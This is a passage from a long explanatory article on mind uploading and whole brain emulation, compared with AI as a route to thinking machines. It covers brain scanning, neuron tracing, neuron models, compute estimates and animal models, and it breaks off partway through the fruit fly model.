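# Mind uploading after artificial intelligence, and the idea of an AI-led Singularity

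## Mind uploading, artificial intelligence and the Singularity in outline

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer by reproducing how their brain works, so that the copy thinks as the original did. Nobody has done this for a human. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) judged this far beyond the capabilities of the time and said it might not be feasible even in theory.

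Artificial intelligence (AI) is the other route to a thinking machine. Engineers build or train a system to do intellectual work, and the system need not resemble a brain. Many writers expect this route to succeed first. Some of them also expect it to bring on a Singularity, a transformation of civilization driven by greater-than-human intelligence.

### Routes to a machine that thinks

The routes differ in how much they take from the brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes AI that programmers build from scratch; neuromorphic AI, which borrows certain key features of the brain's architecture; and emulation. In emulation, researchers scan one human's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Today's AI developers mostly train their systems by running a program on many examples and adjusting its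 internal numbers until its outputs are right.

Each route also needs its own kind of knowledge. A neuromorphic designer has to understand why the brain's arrangements work in order to borrow from them. Emulation, according to Eth, requires less conceptual understanding and more knowledge of detail. The central hypothesis of *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) roadmap for the technology, is that a complete database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate a brain, even if nobody could explain how the parts add up to intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom concede, though, that researchers need some theory of the brain to know which data matter and to test whether a model works.

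Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, although forecasters define the threshold differently. Eth defines AGI as a machine at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence, and he counts brain emulations as one kind. Asking whether AGI or emulation will come first only makes sense if AGI excludes emulations. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Early AI minds would come between today's systems and superintelligence, and would be the first AI systems able to do most human intellectual work. Calling them minds does not imply that they are conscious.

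### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. The pulse runs along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it makes those cells more or less likely to fire. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

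A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The same essay estimates that the extracted map of a human brain would take up a few petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Researchers make connectomes by slicing dead tissue, imaging the slices and tracing each cell from one slice to the next, so the map records the tissue at a single moment. It shows which neurons connect, but it does not by itself show how each neuron responds to its inputs, and it leaves out the update rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. A model without those rules might run for a short while, but it could not learn or form new memories.

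### Emulation and simulation

Most proposals for uploading rely on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a whole brain's causal workings, component by component. The term "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old game console reproduces the operations of the console's processor on a new computer, which can then run the original game, including its bugs. A remake of the game, which looks much the same on the screen but runs on new code, corresponds to what the literature calls a simulation.

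Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not work the same way inside. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They also set a minimum standard for counting as an emulation and treat accuracy separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

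Sandberg and Bostrom express the distinction between simulation and emulation in symbols. A system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the system if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the system's. It emulates the system only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two machines with different internal rules can agree on every output checked so far and still differ on the next.

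No model of a brain could meet the strict version of this test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. For example, an upload could choose tea on a morning when its original chose coffee and still pass.

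### A chatbot trained on letters

Suppose a family trains a chatbot on a dead grandmother's letters, and it greets them the way she did and expresses her opinions about the neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a language model trained on someone's diary, and class it as a simulation.

Training fits such a model to the statistical patterns of the text, and it may be very convincing on subjects the letters cover. If a grandchild asks about a childhood accident that the grandmother remembered but never wrote about, the chatbot will most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the same trace that held it in her brain, or report that there was none.

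The problem is more with the letters than with the software. A million words of English take up about six megabytes, and a connectome of a few petabytes is several hundred million times as large. Raw size exaggerates the gap, because much of any brain's wiring must be common to all humans and could be filled in from other people's scans. But the rest is still far more than the letters can determine, so a great many different brains could have written them.

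The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful about records. His *Mind Uploading* (2014) describes "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI reconstructs a person from their writings, recordings, genetic material, medical data and the testimony of friends. He argues that human brains can only be built in certain ways, so even limited evidence might rule out most of the candidates. This is a serious proposal, but it does not make the family's chatbot an upload. Chalmers wants the AI to rebuild the mechanism, with parts that play the same causal roles as the originals, and he relies on extensive video and detailed brain images for a close match. The chatbot does not attempt to rebuild that mechanism. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. More letters and a larger model would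 improve the chatbot's imitation of the grandmother's prose without reproducing the mechanism behind it.

### A human brain, or one person's brain

A model could have the right kind of mechanism without reproducing any particular individual. Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in emulation, and two of them capture this difference. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as people do. An "individual" emulation also behaves more like one particular brain than like any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal emulation, they suggest checking whether people who knew the animal can recognise it.

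An emulation is an upload only if it reproduces a specific person's brain. Researchers could also build a generic emulation from the data of many brains, taking cell types from one and typical wiring statistics from others. The result might talk and learn without having anyone's memories. Eth places a generic human brain emulation partway between neuromorphic AI and the emulation of a specific person. According to the LessWrong essay, most individual differences lie in the wiring. If that is right, averaging other people's brains can't reproduce those differences, and an upload requires scanning the person's own brain down to its synapses.

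The distinction matters for reading forecasts, because a headline about "the first human brain on a computer" may refer to either kind. Schons thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see that event, probably within the next few decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets the endpoint he envisions as an aggregate, generic brain that does not preserve anybody's personality. On that reading, his forecast could come true without anyone having been uploaded.

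### Whether the upload would be the person

Sandberg and Bostrom's two highest levels of success in brain emulation are an emulation that has conscious experience and one that is the original person. They set both aside as too hard to test, and philosophers have not been able to settle these questions of consciousness and identity either.

Chalmers contrasts biological theories, which hold that only living things can be conscious, with functionalist theories, which hold that the right causal organisation is enough. He favours the functionalist side and argues from gradual replacement. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished at some step, replacing a single neuron would have ended it, which seems incredible. If it faded gradually, the person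 would at some point have badly degraded experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it more likely that consciousness stays. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does, so someone who doubts this can reject the argument.

Whether an upload would be the same person is a harder question, and Chalmers is unsure of the answer. If a scan leaves the original brain intact, there are two beings afterwards, and it is natural to say that the biological one is the person and the digital one is a copy. It is unclear why destroying the biological one would make the copy the person. Yet replacing the brain gradually over several years looks like survival, and it is difficult to say how fast the replacement would have to be before it no longer counted as survival. Philosophers disagree about the related case of a teletransporter that destroys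 a body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival, and 31% accepted or leaned towards calling it death. The answer would matter a great deal to anyone considering being uploaded, but we don't need it to ask when uploading might arrive or what would arrive before it, since we can ask whether a copy remembers and behaves as the original did without deciding whether it is the original.

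### How the ideas developed

Speculation about uploading and about runaway AI developed largely separately. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, though later writers usually date the paper to 1965) reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) described software taking over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron; Sandberg and Bostrom credit it with the first popular account of uploading in technical terms. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already used the word "Singularity" in *Omni* magazine in January 1983; his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists that piece as his first attempt at the idea in print. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*,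 Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the breakthrough came before 2005 or after 2030. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, listed the engineering requirements and open scientific questions for uploading.

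Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence, and copying a brain was not among them. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. Neither tradition therefore began by asking which of the two would arrive first, or by how much, and the answers still conflict. Eth points out that the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of uploads, assumes that uploads come long before engineered AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds essentially no overlap between the expected dates, with AGI well ahead. If AGI does come first, another question is what early AI minds would do in a world without uploads, including whether they would speed up uploading. It is also an open question whether the change they brought about would count as a Singularity or as a large technological change of a more familiar sort.

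## What copying a human brain into a computer would take

To upload a particular person, researchers would first have to preserve that person's brain. They would then cut it up or swell it, image all of it in enough detail to show the synapses, and trace each neuron through the images. After that, they would give each neuron a mathematical model that behaves as the cell did, and run all the models together with some kind of body attached. Laboratories have tried each step on small animals or small pieces of tissue. Scanning a whole human brain is mostly a problem of scale and money, but giving the neurons the right models also requires knowledge that neuroscientists lack.

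### Preserving, cutting and imaging the tissue

In the first step, fixation, technicians pump chemicals through the brain to lock its structure in place, which nobody could survive. They then remove the brain and prepare it for the microscope.

The images must be sharp enough to show the smallest parts of a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the thinnest nerve fibres at about 50 nanometres across and the gap between two cells at a synapse at 20 to 30 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Researchers therefore usually want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, because light waves spread out as they pass through the lens.

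Electron microscopy avoids this limit by using a beam of electrons instead of light. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out, and then image it in layers. Some cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and pass the beam through each one. Others image the surface of a block, remove a thin layer with a knife or a beam of ions, and image the newly exposed surface. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, so it would yield about three million 30-nanometre sections if any knife could cut sections that wide. In practice, laboratories first divide tissue into slabs about a millimetre thick, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that cutting clean slabs gets harder as brains get bigger.

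Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue until a light microscope can show its fine details. Technicians soak a piece of fixed brain in a gel that swells in water, like the absorbent material in nappies. They break down the proteins that hold the tissue rigid, then add water, and the swelling gel pulls the tissue apart evenly. A second round of gel and water enlarges it further. Routine protocols expand tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction, and recent ones reach 40 times. Expanded 20 times in each direction, a 1.2-litre brain would swell to nearly 10,000 litres.

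Both methods destroy the brain. Electron microscopy leaves stained slices or shavings, and expansion leaves a gel in which much of the original chemistry is gone. Nobody yet knows which molecules an emulation needs, so a team that finished a scan and then discovered it had missed an important one might have no tissue left to check. Some electron microscopy methods keep the sections on tape or wafers so they can be re-examined, while others grind away each layer as they go.

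Electron microscope images are grey and show little about which receptors sit at a synapse, but expanded tissue can take up fluorescent antibodies that mark particular proteins. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated LICONN, a method that images the dense tangle of cells and several synaptic proteins in the same volume. It also shows gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that often don't show up in electron microscope images.

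X-rays can image thicker pieces of dead tissue and leave them intact. SYNAPSE, a group of laboratories with large X-ray sources, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, imaging a whole human brain would take a little over two years. But the resolution is 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. Scanners for living people are coarser still and cannot pick out single neurons.

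### How many microscopes, for how long

The time a scan takes depends on how many voxels the brain contains and how many a microscope can record each second. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones. Zanichelli and colleagues put the peak rate of these microscopes at 3.6 billion voxels a second, but the rate falls to 100 to 200 million after allowing for sample changes and breakdowns. From this they project that twenty such machines could scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres in about four years, though nobody has done it.

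The same arithmetic works for a human brain:

- A voxel 10 nanometres wide has a volume of 10⁻¹⁵ cubic millimetres.
- A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.
- At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope needs 6 × 10¹² seconds, which is about 190,000 years.

Finishing in one year would therefore require about 190,000 of these machines running day and night, though this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

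| Method | Voxel size | Voxels per second | Microscope-years for one human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 10 nm cube | 200 million | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy | 10 nm cube | 100 million | 380,000 |
| Electron microscopy | 20 nm cube | 200 million | 24,000 |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | about 10 × 10 × 26 nm | 17 million | 900,000 |

Doubling the voxel width cuts the work by a factor of eight, so the cost depends heavily on whether 20-nanometre voxels are fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. The expansion figure looks poor, but Tavakoli and colleagues used a standard, fairly cheap microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that faster optics could bring expansion up to the speed of electron microscopy. Some light microscopes already image whole mouse brains far faster than that, but at lower resolution.

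The cost is even less certain than the time. Zanichelli and colleagues put an hour on an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000, so 190,000 microscope-years, or 1.7 billion hours, would cost between $1.7 trillion and $8.3 trillion. Owning the microscopes would be cheaper. The same paper prices an advanced instrument at $0.5 million to $10 million, with about as much again for maintenance over three to five years. A $10 million instrument that lasts five years would therefore cost $4 million a year, and the whole scan about $760 billion. The cheapest instruments would bring the total under $40 billion, but they probably couldn't scan as fast.

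Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, since the microscopes would already be paid for. He starts from a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse connectome, assumes that software will take over nearly all the checking, and multiplies by 1,000. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so on his assumptions the cost could easily be two or three times higher. Cheaper microscopes would lower the cost. He gives error bars of at least tenfold on his budget for a complete human emulation.

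The images would also need storage. At two bytes per voxel, a brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, which matches one byte per voxel. All the digital storage in the world came to roughly 16 zettabytes in 2025. But the raw images are several hundred thousand times as large as the finished wiring map, and much of their data can be discarded. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128 times without spoiling the later tracing. At that ratio, 2.4 zettabytes would become about 19 exabytes, which a large data-centre operator could store. Moving the data also looks manageable, since a scan spread over a year would produce about 600 terabits a second uncompressed, and the network inside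 a Google data centre has carried about twenty times that.

### Tracing the neurons

Software next has to work out which voxels belong to which cell. A neural network marks the cell boundaries in each image and follows each fibre from one image to the next. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two into one, and one false join can attach thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. Even rare mistakes add up quickly, because a one-millimetre fibre crosses 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing, and some fibres run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

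People then correct the mistakes by hand. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, taken from a patient during epilepsy surgery. Their software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but an expert needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the first release contained 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or around 150 million people working full time for a year.

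Software has been closing this gap quickly. Google's tracing system PATHFINDER, described in a 2025 preprint, reportedly makes correction 84 times as fast on high-quality images. Even with that gain, correcting a whole human brain would take more than three billion hours, so the human work has to shrink by several more orders of magnitude. Schons calculates that mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require a total cost of one cent per neuron, whereas recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron.

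Another approach is to make the cells easier to tell apart. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to carry genes into neurons, so that each cell makes its own combination of marker proteins, which serves as a barcode. Researchers could then match a fragment on one side of a damaged slice with its other half by barcode alone. Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give about 33 million combinations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million of a human brain's neurons would still have the same barcode as a cell they form a synapse with, but they think this error rate compares well with that of tracing cells by shape. Delivering the genes is harder, because one of the better viruses, injected into the blood, reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells. The neurons also have to make the proteins while they are alive, so someone who hoped to be uploaded this way would need gene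 therapy throughout the brain before dying.

### Giving each neuron a working model

To make the finished map run, researchers have to replace every neuron with equations that turn incoming signals into outgoing ones.

The simplest common choice, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a leaky container for electric charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ the time the charge takes to leak away. When u reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and the voltage resets. Simulating a neuron this way takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time.

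Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a much more realistic model in 1952, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. It describes the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and it reproduces the shape of the electrical pulse as well as its timing. Running it takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, because the branches of a real neuron do some of the computing. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes. The most detailed simulations track individual atoms, but they typically cover a few billionths of a second or less, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second or longer to open.

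Researchers understand the physics of how a neuron responds over a few milliseconds fairly well. Finding the model's settings for each cell is harder. In a small transparent fish, researchers can watch most of the brain's neurons at work and adjust the model until it matches. They can't do this in people, though surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once through a probe during an operation, for 10 to 20 minutes. Even good recordings may not reveal the right settings, because different settings can produce the same activity.

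An emulation of a human would therefore have to infer most of its settings from the dead tissue. There is some evidence that this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that size reliably predicted strength. But this finding covers only synaptic strength in one region of the mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the general problem of reading function from structure as unsolved. They propose learning the relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and function, and then applying it to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that human neurons follow rules learned largely from other species.

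### The update rules

Synapses change on several timescales while the brain is working. Over milliseconds to seconds, a synapse that has just been active may strengthen briefly, or weaken because it has used up its supply of chemical messenger. A well-tested model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram represents this supply as a stock that runs down with use and then refills. Changes that last for hours or days probably underlie most learning, but they are much less well understood. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new connections and drop old ones.

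Modellers have rules for the slower changes. Under the best known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending cell fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakens when the order is reversed. The simple form of this rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More elaborate versions track the calcium that flows into the receiving cell. The changes that all these rules describe depend on a chain of molecular reactions that lasts hours or days and is very hard to observe at a single synapse in living tissue.

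Better microscopes alone will not reveal how synapses change. A scan could show that a synapse is large, but not how much larger it would have grown after a night's sleep. To learn the rule for such changes, researchers need to know the synapse's state before and after, and everything that happened to it in between. Methods sharp enough to show the whole synapse in detail kill the tissue, so they can be used only once on each sample. Laboratories can stimulate many similar neurons in a dish and scan different ones at different times, but neurons may behave differently in a dish than in a brain.

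The molecular machinery is probably much the same from person to person, so researchers might need to work out most of the rules only once. But the rules may have to be precise, because even slight changes in the chemistry of synapses can affect memory. A dose of a common sedative such as a benzodiazepine causes such a change, and people may remember nothing of the hours that follow.

### An upload with frozen synapses

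Suppose researchers left out the slow rules and fixed every synapse at the strength it had in the scan. If the rest of the model was good enough, the upload might recognise a photograph of its childhood street and say who lived next door, because those memories would be in the copied wiring. It could also follow a short question, because ongoing activity and fast changes at its synapses would keep the start of the sentence available until the end.

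But once that activity died down, the network would be the same as before, and an hour later the upload would not recognize the person who had asked the question. It would fail as a continuation of somebody's life, though a scientist might still find it very useful for studying how a brain responds to a drug over a few seconds.

Specialists do not fully agree on whether a brain copy without long-term learning would count as an emulation. The minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues give on their website requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types and realistic timing, but does not mention long-term learning. Schons argues that any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring caused by activity. Schons's requirement is the one that matters for uploading, but a future "human brain emulation" could be announced that meets only the weaker standard.

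Adding slightly wrong learning rules to a frozen upload might not improve it. The upload would otherwise stay as close to the original brain as the scan allowed, but faulty rules would alter its synapses every minute, and its old memories could deteriorate along with the new ones.

### A body for the upload

A brain with no input would have nothing to see or do, and people deprived of sensation or movement lose some function. An upload therefore needs at least a simulated body in a simulated world, or a robot. Researchers have already developed programs that simulate bodies and their surroundings, mainly for robotics and the study of human movement.

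There is disagreement about how closely an upload's body must match the old one. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the case for a close match. A person's skills are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, so a pianist given generic hands might have to learn to play again. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also constantly affect mood and drives. But people who lose limbs, receive new organs or hear through an implant remain recognisably themselves, which suggests that a looser match would be enough if the upload could adapt to it. Adapting is a form of learning, so this would only work for an upload with working update rules.

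### The computer

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimates that emulating one human brain in real time would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, and between 5 × 10¹⁵ and about 10²⁸ bits of storage. The range is wide because no one knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. El Capitan, a supercomputer that performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, could in theory run more than a thousand brains at the lowest estimate, but a single brain would need over 500 billion El Capitans at the highest.

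The 2025 report narrows the range by choosing two levels of detail. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with simple synapses, and the other uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments and synapses that change over the short term. According to the website, emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Neither level includes long-term learning, hormones or the brain's non-neuronal cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a faithful emulation might need far more than either.

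Moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. A brain model does little arithmetic for each synapse, but it has more than a hundred trillion of them, so the chips spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory and passing signals to one another. Hardware has improved more slowly at moving data than at arithmetic. Every two years over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has grown by a factor of 3, the speed at which chips read memory by 1.6, and the speed of the links between chips by 1.4.

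In the largest attempt so far, in 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs). They estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, which Schons attributes mainly to chips waiting for messages from other chips.

One author has roughly estimated, with the help of an AI model, that running a single upload in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The estimate uses the more detailed of the report's two levels and assumes 170 trillion synapses, each described by 16 bytes.

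If the program updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second and reads 16 bytes per synapse each time, it must read about 27 exabytes a second. An H100 chip reads about 3 terabytes a second, so reading alone would take nine million chips. The arithmetic, at eight operations per synapse per update, would take only about 200,000.

Most of those updates would be unnecessary, because neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so in most steps no signal reaches a given synapse. An event-driven program leaves the synapse alone until a signal arrives, then calculates how it has changed since the previous one. The author estimates that this method and the use of shorter numbers reduce the arithmetic to what about 5,000 chips can handle, even with long-term learning included, and that reading speed is then no longer the limit.

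The machine still has to hold every synapse in memory, even the inactive ones. Long-term learning doubles the memory needed for each synapse to 32 bytes, or a little over 5 petabytes in all. Storing each number in fewer bits reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes, which fills roughly 40,000 chips (44,000 before rounding). If the weakest synapses can be deleted, the total might fall to 2 petabytes or even 1, which the author rounds to 20,000 and 10,000 chips.

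The figures on the 2025 report's website give nearly the same answer. Dividing 1 to 3 petabytes by 80 gigabytes per chip gives 12,500 to 37,500 chips. Schons's figure for a human model is 20,000 GPUs, although that is for the simplest kind of neuron. These estimates aren't independent, because the rough calculation took its requirements per neuron and synapse from the report's data. Their agreement shows that the division is right, but both could still rest on wrong assumptions about biology.

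Two of the assumptions look especially doubtful. The first is that a detailed brain model would keep working after losing half its synapses, which nobody has shown. If the synapses can't be removed, the estimate stays near its upper end. If the variables for learning also need full precision, memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes and the number of chips to about 56,000. The second is that the network can synchronize thousands of chips ten thousand times a second. Lu and colleagues' far simpler model lost most of its speed to synchronization.

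The number of chips needed will fall as memory per chip grows. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 12,000 of them. Even the larger counts are below the 100,000 H100s that the company xAI first installed in its Colossus data centre. If the report's middle level of detail is enough, a computer big enough for one upload already exists, but the scan and the rules to run on it are still missing.

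## What the worm, fish, fly and mouse models have achieved

Laboratories have scanned the whole brains of some small animals and built working models from the scans. These models show how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring can explain and what else a model needs, though none is a faithful emulation.

Modellers also need recordings from living neurons, both to set their equations and to check the results. The usual method in small animals is calcium imaging. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. It changes too slowly to show every electrical pulse, so the film records roughly how busy each neuron was. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for how far mapping and recording had got by 2025:

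| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to the synapse | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several individuals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
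| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% | about 100 |

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons by the usual count. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the job, so they traced the neurons on printed microscope images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. The map combines sections from five animals, including a larva and a male, so no single worm ever had exactly that wiring. Other groups have since mapped about ten individuals and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

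OpenWorm, a community project launched around 2011, combined the 1986 wiring diagram with a simulated body. Its model worm can crawl, but its neurons send signals to the muscles without receiving feedback from its senses. Only a few of the worm's ion channels have been recorded with electrodes, so the modellers took many values for their model from other species.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons, a body with 96 muscles and a simulated environment, and it wriggles towards an attractive substance on a zigzag path, as real worms do. The team compared five of the model neurons with electrode recordings, and the whole network's activity with calcium imaging. They did not know the properties of most synapses, so they used a program to search for values that reproduced real worms' activity. Different values can produce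 the same activity, so the match is weak evidence that the program found the real ones. The model also covers less than half of the worm's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90%.

### Why the worm still lacks an emulation

People often cite the worm C. elegans as evidence against uploading. They argue that if researchers have had its wiring diagram for four decades and still have not faithfully copied its 302 neurons, copying the 86 billion in a human brain looks hopeless.

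Schons replies that modellers lacked data, not computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, over six times as many as the worm has. But modellers did not know what numbers to put into the equations, and could not get them from the wiring diagram. Many of the worm's neurons also pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of firing pulses, so the standard equations for firing neurons don't describe them.

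The worm is also hard to measure. To use an electrode, researchers have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold it still, and even then they can record only one or a few cells. Filming is difficult because a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005.

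Later experiments found that the wiring diagram also missed some of the signals. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and no model of the worm includes them.

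Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what each neuron would do next, without using the wiring. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from how quickly the errors fell as data was added, that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. A model that used the wiring might need fewer. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed a more direct approach of stimulating every neuron systematically to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

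Schons is right about computing power, and his reply means that the worm's history doesn't show emulation to be impossible. There is less reason for optimism about uploading people. Worm researchers can breed thousands of nearly identical animals, alter their genes and activate their neurons one by one. Nobody can do this to a person who wants to be uploaded, so most of what researchers learn from such experiments would have to come from the dead brain.

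### The zebrafish larva

A young zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can film most of its brain while the animal is alive. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva, roughly once a second for about two hours. They held its head in a gel, left its tail free, and showed it moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli in nine conditions. Then they scanned the same brain with an electron microscope.

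Lueckmann and colleagues released the recordings in 2025 as ZAPBench, a benchmark for predicting brain activity. A program receives a stretch of the recording and must forecast what each neuron does next. One of the nine conditions is kept out of the training data to test whether a program can predict activity in a situation it wasn't trained on. In one early attempt, Immer and colleagues trained a neural network directly on the video of the brain. It beat programs that use each neuron's separate trace when given only a short stretch of earlier activity, but did about as well as they did when given a longer one. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help.

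Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not make such a network an emulation, because it includes neither the fish's wiring nor a body. The dataset will become more useful when the team finishes tracing the neurons, because modellers can then test whether knowing this fish's connections helps predict its activity. In early 2026, Schons reported that the team expected the full connectome that year and that the project had cost more than $10 million since 2019.

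A smaller circuit already provides some evidence that wiring helps predict neural activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of one larval fish's brainstem that holds the eyes in position, and built a very simple model in which the number of synapses set the strength of each connection. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position was distributed among the cells of 20 other fish. But this reflex circuit probably varies little between fish, and a model built from one animal may predict others less well for circuits that store what an individual has learned.

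In May 2026 an article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, put full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly three to eight years away. Schons gives the same range, but the article draws on the 2025 report he led, so the two estimates are not independent.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has the best-mapped brain of any animal with complex behaviour. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its errors.

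Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. It includes over 127,400 neurons, just enough for the 90% threshold, and treats each one as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

w_ij = s_i × n_ij × W

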